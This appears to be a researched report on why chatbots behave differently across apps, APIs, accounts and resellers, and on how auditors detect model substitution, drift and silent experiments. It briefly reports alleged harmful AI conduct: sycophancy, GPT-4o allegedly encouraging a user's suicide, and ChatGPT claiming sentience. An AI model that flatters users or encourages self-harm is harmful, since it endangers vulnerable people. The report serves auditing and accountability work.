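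Scarso and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 rated it higher through the API than on the website in November 2025, with averages of 34.7 and 12.6, while Gemini 3 Pro rated it lower through the API in February 2026, with averages of 15.0 and 35.7. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the argument in all 15 attempts on the website, but gave it 25 every time through the API. All the models rated two ordinary scientific control statements correctly, so the gaps between the website and the API do not reflect a general difference in scientific knowledge.

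Other traits may also differ. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found that their answers expressed less hostility through the API than through the app.

### Differences caused by personalization

Most of these audits used new accounts or blank conversations, to keep a user's history from affecting the answers. But ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on an ordinary user's history. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models through the API, without any user history.

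The users received much more varied answers than the API returned. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time for real users. The figures for the clothing company Patagonia were 91% and 37%. On one medical question with four possible answers, the models gave each answer to at least one user.

The participants' accounts may have differed in plan, settings and variant as well as history, so the extra variety can't all be attributed to personalization. If an experiment covered 1% of users, a sample of 400 accounts would have a 98% chance of including at least one affected account, but nobody could identify that account from a single reply to each prompt.

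The researchers therefore also tested personalization by itself. They simulated users by adding either earlier conversations or a short user description to API requests, with ten users of each kind, and asked 514 academic knowledge questions for each user. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one. When requests to GPT-4o mini included earlier conversations, 23% of the questions received at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary API runs.

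This is better evidence that personalization can change answers, because the researchers controlled what they added. It does not show how large the effect is in the real apps, which do not disclose how they choose and use personal information. The result also means that turning off memory, as Jennifer Wang and colleagues did in their audit of seven chatbots, makes the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use.

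### Why the cause of a gap remains unknown

The studies disagree about whether the app or the API behaves better partly because they measured different things. An app can be more agreeable than the API in everyday quarrels and more cautious about delusions, since a company may want its chatbot to be both friendly and safe. This would explain why Klem and Peters found more sycophancy in three apps, while GPT-4o behaved better in the app in the conversations about delusions. It would not explain DeepSeek's result, or why two teams got different results for ChatGPT on nearly the same test.

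To find the cause of a gap between app and API answers, a researcher would need to change one layer of the system and keep the others fixed. Outsiders can do this with the system prompt and some settings in the API, but not in the app, where the company controls the weights, the router, the filters and the user's assignment in any experiment. Statistical tests can sometimes show that two sets of answers come from different models, but a difference in the text may also come from a changed prompt.

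The gap between Grok's website and its API may involve a hidden variant, but no one outside the company can confirm this. When Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4 on the website between October 27 and November 3, 2025, its ratings of the pseudo-scientific argument ranged from 10 to 92. Between November 8 and 11, they were all between 70 and 75. The average rating through the API stayed at 24.8 throughout. The researchers concluded that xAI had silently changed the website's version, and noted that Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on November 7.

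Another possible explanation is that the researchers' accounts may have been moved to an early build of Grok 4.1 that still carried the name Grok 4. The second set of tests fell within xAI's silent rollout of Grok 4.1, and the website's new average of 71.0 is almost the same as the 71.7 that Grok 4.1 Fast received there later that month, after its release. But Grok 4 Fast, an older model, scored 70 through the API, and a new system prompt could also have raised the ratings. Only xAI's records could show which happened.

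## Statistical tests for which model is answering

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can still test which model is answering by comparing answers. If two services run the same model with the same settings, each possible answer to a prompt has the same probability on both, even though individual answers vary. A tester can collect answers from a trusted reference and from the suspect endpoint, the address that receives an API customer's requests. The tester then measures the difference between the two sets and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

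### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical test. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the sets is then

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

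If the reference answers and the suspect answers come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two suspect answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a suspect answer match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the 1,000 splits give a distance of 6 or more, the observed distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

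The researchers tried the test on open models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The test's median power (the rate at which it detected altered copies) was 77.4% for copies that were compressed or had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own trusted copies for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

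Compression, a watermark or a settings error could each cause a failure, so a failure does not show that a company cheated. Some gaps were large, however. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with the company before publication.

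### What comparisons of text miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how easily a substitution could escape the available tests. They trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, using 10,000 examples of each. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

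Other simple checks did little better. When asked about themselves, models usually named the right family but gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of academic knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word was too strict, because even with random sampling turned off, answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

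Gao and colleagues' test also had low power. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when a compressed copy answered every request. On larger models, its power fell to about 5% when the compressed copy answered a fifth of the requests, the same rate at which it flags an honest endpoint. These results are much worse than the 2024 median, although that median also covered more drastic changes.

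Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token and which some APIs return with the text. But a provider can stop returning them. The researchers concluded that no software-only test was reliable against a determined provider, and pointed to secure hardware that can certify which model it is running.

A provider that wants to deceive testers can also treat recognizable test questions differently from ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a test that sends ordinary user messages, each only once. The tester also collects 100 answers to each message from a local copy of the model. Each answer, including the API's, is scored by how low its tokens rank among the local copy's predictions for the next token. The tester then finds where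 the API's score ranks among the 100 local scores.

If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. With 100 messages, about ten of the API's answers should fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks, ten in the next tenth, and so on. A different model produces more answers than expected in some parts of the range. A standard test can be used to check whether the unevenness is too large to be explained by chance.

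Zhu and colleagues allowed for partial substitution by averaging statistical power over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. For a copy of Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits per weight, their test averaged 39% and Gao and colleagues' test averaged 21%. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. Hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%. Changes to a system prompt can therefore be easier to detect than changes to the weights, although these instructions were more extreme than a company would be likely to try in an A/B test.

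A test on a live service also showed that a trivial difference can make a method flag a model. Gao and colleagues' older method always flagged Mistral's model on the Hugging Face API, while the rank test rarely did. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, Gao and colleagues' method rarely flagged the model either.

### A test worked through in steps

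The easiest test to understand uses questions about obscure facts. All good models know the capital of France, so that question cannot tell them apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model guesses differently each time. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while others answer differently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions as a fingerprint. The steps below use its published percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6, converted into approximate counts.

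1. **Find the questions.** The tester asks the official endpoint to propose little-known facts with numerical answers, then asks for each number several times with different wordings and settings. Only questions that always get the same answer stay in the set. For Sonnet, 224 remained.
2. **Check the reference against itself.** The tester asks the official endpoint all 224 questions again. Three answers, or 1.3%, no longer matched.
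3. **Allow for luck.** Three mismatches might be unusually few, so the test assumes a higher rate, the upper limit of a 99% confidence interval. Here this is about 4.4%, or ten mismatches in 224.
4. **Question the suspect.** The tester asks the suspect endpoint the same questions. At one reseller, about 30 answers differed from the stored ones.
5. **Calculate the probability.** If the true rate were 4.4%, 16 or more mismatches would occur about 4% of the time, and 30 or more less than once in a million. The test flags anything below 5%, so this endpoint failed.

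Another reseller's endpoint passed despite having about 12 mismatches, four times as many as the official endpoint. Passing means only that the tester found too little evidence of a difference.

In trials on 16 commercial models, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself. But 16 trials can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%, which would still produce no false alarms 5% of the time. A later round of 28 trials, also without a false alarm, lowers that limit to about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

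Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints on six resellers' platforms and flagged seven, two of them only narrowly. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models. Across seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with resellers substituting cheaper models to save money, but the test cannot show why the answers differed.

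The test is designed not to flag some changes. In one trial, the researchers gave honest endpoints different system prompts, temperatures and reference material. Their test raised no alarms in 30 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' test raised 29. A customer checking whether a reseller is cheating would call those 29 alarms false, but a researcher trying to reproduce a chatbot's behavior might call them correct, because a different system prompt makes a different variant. The fact test suits the customer's purpose, but it would probably miss an A/B test of two system prompts on the same model.

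### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also save money by sending only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using a difference between substitution and honest changes in settings. A higher temperature or a new system prompt makes all of an endpoint's answers slightly more or less likely under the named model, while a substitute adds a few very unlikely answers to an otherwise normal batch.

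The tester runs the named model locally and scores how unlikely each API answer is under that model. Next, the tester finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected score. The limit for this count comes from local simulations of 16 to 19 honest configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven in 200, so eight would raise an alarm.

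The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they took to be honest from the providers' documentation and a short check of the settings. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure the test's power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they had generated from the named model. When substitutes wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

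After Mei and colleagues adjusted the 2024 test and the rank test to tolerate the same settings an honest provider might use, neither caught any of the main substitutions at that rate. They compared the tests only on short answers and used their own adaptations of the competing methods. Still, the comparison shows how much power a test can lose when it must accept all of those settings.

The new test failed almost completely when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the named model, running on its developer's own platform. With long answers, the test detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of 400 answers. The same version was much easier to detect on another company's servers. This weakness matters for A/B tests because a company usually compares a model with a closely related one.

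### What happens to research that uses resellers

Substitution also affects published research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. Researchers use them because official access can be expensive or unavailable, for instance in China. The team found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

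An audit between September and December 2025 covered eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. At the third, the model advertised as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

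The strength of this evidence depends on the program's error rate. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints whose models they knew, its false alarm rate was 3%, which would mean fewer than one false alarm, on average, among 24 correctly labeled endpoints. But Fang and colleagues got five false alarms from the same program in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, a rate that would mean seven or eight among 24. The two teams set the program up differently, and in Zhang and colleagues' audit it correctly identified all eight models on their official APIs, which supports the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the mismatches as evidence of deceptive claims about the model, but not as proof of each operator's intent.

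The accuracy scores do not depend on the fingerprints. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, a test of identity alone would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

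Safety results also differed. In one jailbreak-resistance test, Gemini's answers had an average harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have reported that the model was safer than it was. The resellers' prices did not predict how much accuracy their customers lost.

### The need for a trusted reference

All these tests compare the suspect with something the tester already trusts.

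| Test | Trusted reference | Can it check a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Yes, if the tester trusts an official API |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 answers per prompt from a local copy | No, because it needs the weights |
| Fang and colleagues | Stored answers from an official API | Yes, if the official API offers the model |
| Mei and colleagues | Scores from a local copy | No, because it needs the weights |

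Customers of a reseller can compare its model with a reference, the model company's own API. Outsiders have no such reference if the company itself gives different variants to its chatbot's users. The company controls both arms of the experiment, usually has not published either model's weights, and may not offer the experimental model anywhere else.

The official API is a poor substitute because the app has extra layers, so a sensitive test such as Gao and colleagues' would probably find a difference between the two even if no experiment were running. The fact test tolerates different system prompts, so it is a more promising way to check whether an app uses the same model as a particular snapshot, provided the tester can switch off web search. But if the answers matched no available snapshot, the tester would learn only that the model was unfamiliar.

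Without a reference, a tester can still compare accounts with each other to check whether they all receive answers from the same distribution. This requires no assumption about which variant is normal. The tester sends the same prompts from every account at about the same time and uses Gao and colleagues' distance to compare each account's answers with the rest. Repeatedly shuffling the answers among the accounts at random shows how much difference to expect by chance.

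To be fairly sure of reaching a 5% arm, a tester needs 59 accounts, and sending 25 prompts ten times from each takes 14,750 messages. A tester who flagged every account with a p-value below 5% would flag about three even if all 59 had the same variant. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the limit to about 0.08% and makes real differences harder to detect.

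Differences in plan, location, personalization or predicted age could explain even a clear difference between accounts, so the accounts should match on everything the tester can see. Repeating the test on another day helps to separate sticky assignment, in which an account stays in the same experimental arm, from noise, because a difference caused by the experiment should reappear. The test can detect an experiment only if it uses prompts that the experiment affects.

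### Tracking changes over time

A tester can also compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggested. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had already compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime, and the benefit of asking the models to reason step by step changed in opposite directions. The request raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points in March but made no difference in June. For GPT-3.5, it made no difference in March but raised accuracy by 15.8 points in June.

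Repeating benchmarks often enough to catch every change is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between requests, so the test compares the averages from two periods. As in the 2024 test, randomly reassigning the measurements to the two periods shows how large a difference chance would produce.

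The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The new test separated altered from unaltered models with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.67. The new test could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the older test.

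Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 36 probable changes across six providers. Nine of these were on the 14 Fireworks endpoints, a rate of about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. The method detects new hardware and software as well as new weights, so these figures do not show how often a provider changed the model itself. The method also needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and a chat app that returns only text does not provide them.

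When a product doesn't provide log probabilities, a tracker has to measure performance instead. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes an independent tracker that ran a set of programming tasks in Claude Code every day and looked for statistically significant declines. Its operators started it after Anthropic's account of the faults of August and September 2025. It always used the latest release of Claude Code, so it measured the product as customers received it, including changes to the system prompt and settings.

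Daily scores are noisy, however. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and Claude Code normally solved half of them, the margin of error for one day would be about 14 percentage points. A large fault would show up at once, but a three-point drop, about the size Anthropic measured after shortening Claude Code's replies, would be too small to detect from one day to the next. Averaging over several weeks makes small declines easier to see, but a short experiment may have ended by then.

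Tracking can reveal large shifts, such as the reversal in GPT-5's behavior between August and October 2025. But tracking one account cannot distinguish a change for everybody from that account's move to another arm of an experiment. Following many accounts gives a tester more evidence. If all of them change on the same day, a general release or a fault is likely. If the change gradually spreads to all of them, the company is probably rolling it out in stages. If a few accounts change together and later change back while the others stay the same, an experiment is a good explanation, although a sticky routing fault could produce the same pattern.

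## Why reported failures often cannot be reproduced

Most people who report a chatbot failure describe what happened on one account. An engineer or researcher who then tries to reproduce it may have a different variant, so the attempt can easily fail even when the report is true. In the hypothetical example of a 5% arm, this happened 87% of the time. Companies have had the same difficulty investigating their own products.

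### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and resolved the last of them on April 20. The three changes that caused the complaints ran at different times and reached different customers.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Who had it | How a checker could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | By setting the effort to high |
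| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | By starting a new session |
| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | By using the API |

Two customers using the same model in early April could therefore get very different results. One who kept the default effort and came back to a session after a long lunch had both problems, while one who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks had neither. From April 11 to 15, none of the three changes was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, so anyone who checked a March complaint that week would have found nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with the date and with the features people used. A separate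 cause, the plan-mode test, made some users' plans terse in March.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

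The bug had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, even though, unlike an outside checker, they had the source code and could look up every experiment.

The length limit went undetected for a different reason. It capped the model at 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of internal testing. It found the 3% drop, on one evaluation, only when it ran a broader set during the investigation, and it removed the instruction at once.

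Anthropic stated that none of this affected the API, which is consistent with the causes. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API to investigate the complaints could have correctly reported that the model was unchanged, even though customers were right that the product had become worse.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually release any change that might weaken the model. A gradual release limits how many customers a mistake can affect, but it makes individual reports harder to check during the rollout. The company said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

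### Faults that moved between servers

The three faults of August and September 2025 were in the servers, so they affected the API as well. The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the fault began on August 5 with about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

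About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A fault in a small share of requests can affect that many people because each person sends many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

The routing was sticky, meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so an affected user had good reason to be sure of the problem. A colleague who tried the same request in a new session would still have reached the right server about 84% of the time in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. On Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, so someone checking there would have needed more than 250,000 requests, on average, to encounter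 the fault once.

A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies. The third, in software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices for the next word. This fault could come and go depending on unrelated calculations or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but undid the related change there as a precaution.

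The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

Public information about the faults also came late. On September 9, Anthropic described faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. The post-mortem eight days later listed Opus 4.1 among the models that had produced corrupted text in late August.

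The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that many users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude or quietly changing the model. Anthropic confirmed the decline but attributed it to bugs. Users' reports can thus be good evidence that something has changed without reliably identifying the cause.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-reply affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also lost accuracy each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and a growing share of sessions used this feature.

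OpenAI began by reducing the number of possible variants. It moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, removed more than 60 feature flags and started removing 80 more. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, a detail that users could not have supplied.

The search still missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer Fitch, traces it to a security change that reached customers on October 1, 2025. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from the user's own, and some then fell back to another way of working without showing an error message. Fitch found that the fault occurred only in the released version on computers set up in certain ways. Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and dates the fix to the next day.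 The fix supports the diagnosis but does not show how many of the autumn's complaints the fault explained.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

A company cannot investigate every complaint this thoroughly. The Codex team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports it received from the usual variation in feedback. Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose a chatbot fails at 10% of tasks and a million people each give it ten tasks a day. On any given day, about 1,600 of them will see it fail at least half their tasks, even if everyone has the same variant.

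People's standards also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the beginning.

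Individual voters became harsher over time. Novelty wearing off cannot fully explain this, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions may explain part of the trend, since the data do not include the text of the prompts, but controlling for the prompts' recorded language, subject and difficulty reduced it only to 1.63 points a month.

This drift was slow and affected almost all the models. At the same pace, dissatisfaction would rise by only two or three points in six weeks, so rising standards are a poor explanation for a sudden jump in complaints about one product. They better explain a gradual decline that people report in every chatbot at once. Chen and colleagues corrected for rising standards by subtracting the trend in votes on the other models. Before the correction, 17 of 18 fixed models seemed to be getting worse, and the average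 decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average decline was 0.19 points a month.

How people use a chatbot can also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared fixed models with models trained on more recent prompts. The fixed models lost more often as the time gap grew. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people's ratings of a model's replies fell as a conversation went on, while their ratings of human-written replies rose slightly. A user who moves from short questions to long projects may therefore get worse answers even though the chatbot has not changed.

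### Which variant a harmed person had

The question of variants is more serious in lawsuits over harm, because a court may need to know what the company supplied to a particular person. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. It alleges that GPT-4o deepened Carrier's isolation and encouraged the suicide. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

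The complaint compares dated messages with OpenAI's announced updates to GPT-4o. Its passage on the sycophantic update of April 2025 cites a reply from April 21 as an example of the model's changed tone, but OpenAI did not begin the general release of that update until April 24. The reply may have come from the late-March version, which was also too flattering, or Carrier may have been in the A/B test of the new one. The date of the message doesn't show which version produced the reply, though OpenAI's experiment logs could.

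OpenAI had also withdrawn the April update about two months before Carrier's last conversations, so another version of GPT-4o must have produced those replies. An expert who tried to reproduce the conversations would need to know which later version Carrier had. The withdrawal does not defeat the claim, which concerns the design of GPT-4o more generally, including its memory and humanlike manner.

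Another plaintiff, John Jacquez, relies on similar timing. According to Futurism's *Reality Break*, transcripts in his lawsuit show ChatGPT declaring itself a sentient being within a day of a memory upgrade in April 2025. The upgrade is a plausible cause because it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. But Jacquez says he was already in active psychosis by then, and the announced release date does not show when the upgrade reached his account.

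Companies keep records beyond the text of the chats. PPC Land reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The family also links a rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT to changes in GPT-4o's safety rules, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened*. To test that link, an expert would need to know which rules applied to his account on each date.

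### Who can obtain the records

Users can save their own conversations, but the company's copies may not last long. When someone deletes a chat from a personal account, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. People harmed by another person's use of a chatbot may have no transcript. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* describes a case in which a stalking victim alleges that OpenAI is withholding information about threats discussed in the stalker's chats.

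Courts can order a company to hand over millions of conversations. In its copyright case, The New York Times wanted to search 120 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to trace how the answers had changed over 23 months, and OpenAI offered 20 million, The Decoder reported. A judge ordered the company to provide 20 million with identifying details removed, and in December 2025 refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Removing those details protects users, but it may also prevent an expert from detecting sticky assignment by following one account over time.

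On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that most of the conversations are due to become public on December 8. OpenAI had argued for keeping them sealed, partly under a US law on the privacy of electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT.

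Such a transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote but may not identify which variant wrote it. Van Rootselaar, the shooter, opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first in June 2025. If OpenAI assigned experiments by account ID, the two accounts could have been in different arms. The judge also noted that the shooter had identified as a minor, so OpenAI's age prediction, introduced in January 2026, may have moved the second account to the teen version.

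Lawyers would therefore need to request the release, routing and experiment records as well as the conversations. According to Tech Justice Law, a San Francisco court has handled a group of similar suits against OpenAI together since February 2026, so the plaintiffs could seek those records jointly. Florida's Attorney General sued in June 2026 over "ChatGPT as used in Florida". For that suit, records of how many people in the state had each variant would be more useful than evidence about one user's variant.

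### What a useful report contains

Two complaints on OpenAI's developer forum show how much specific details help an engineer reproduce a failure. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a user writes that steps in a prepared demonstration took two minutes each before the previous day's update and 20 minutes after it. An engineer could rerun that demonstration on both versions. *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading* begins "Maybe it’s me" and describes a gradual decline over about a month. This complaint may be equally true, but it gives an engineer much less to test.

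An incident form that records only the product's name and the date has the same weakness, whether a user fills it in voluntarily or a company is legally required to. The following details would help distinguish the possible causes.

| Detail | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Exact time and time zone | A temporary fault or rollout from a lasting problem |
| App version, plan, model and settings | A change in the product from a change in the model |
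| The full conversation, with any long breaks | A fault that needs a resumed or very long session from a general one |
| The same saved prompts, with answers from an earlier date | A real change from higher standards or harder questions |
| Several repeats in new conversations | A persistent problem from an unlucky answer |
| The same prompts on other accounts at the same time | A problem for everyone from one limited to certain accounts |
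| A variant identifier, meaning a code for the exact configuration | An experiment or routing fault from ordinary variation |

Users can supply most of these details, but the variant identifier has to come from the company's software. The identifier would also help the company decide which complaints to investigate first. In the invented example, 5% of users had variant B. If the company sorted 100 genuine reports by variant, it would expect about 51 to come from B, compared with five if the variants were equally safe. That imbalance would justify an investigation before anyone had reproduced a report.

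## Whether published safety results describe the model people use

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the results of its safety tests. Regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the model use these results as evidence of how it behaves. The results are good evidence only if people use the same system that the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall tried to confirm this for nine companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and could not confirm it for any of them.

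### The review of nine providers

The nine companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each, on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. They fixed the scoring guide before they began and backed each score with a dated quotation from a public page or an API response. They searched for a counterexample before accepting that every company had failed a question. One author did all the scoring and the other then checked the evidence, so the study doesn't measure how often two independent raters would agree.

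OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8. Meta's API was open only to some customers for part of the study, which left less for the researchers to inspect. Seven of the questions concern safety evaluations.

| Question | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
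| Does the company publish safety results as numbers? | 7 (all but Mistral and DeepSeek) |
| Does it repeat and republish its evaluations when it updates a model? | 6 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Cohere) |
| Does it compare the safety of successive versions? | 6 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, AI21) |
| Does it compare the safety of models in different tiers, such as standard and mini? | 6 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Cohere) |
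| Does it name the exact version it tested? | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Can an outsider match the model in the API to a published evaluation? | 0 |
| Does the company tie its usage policy to particular versions? | 0 |

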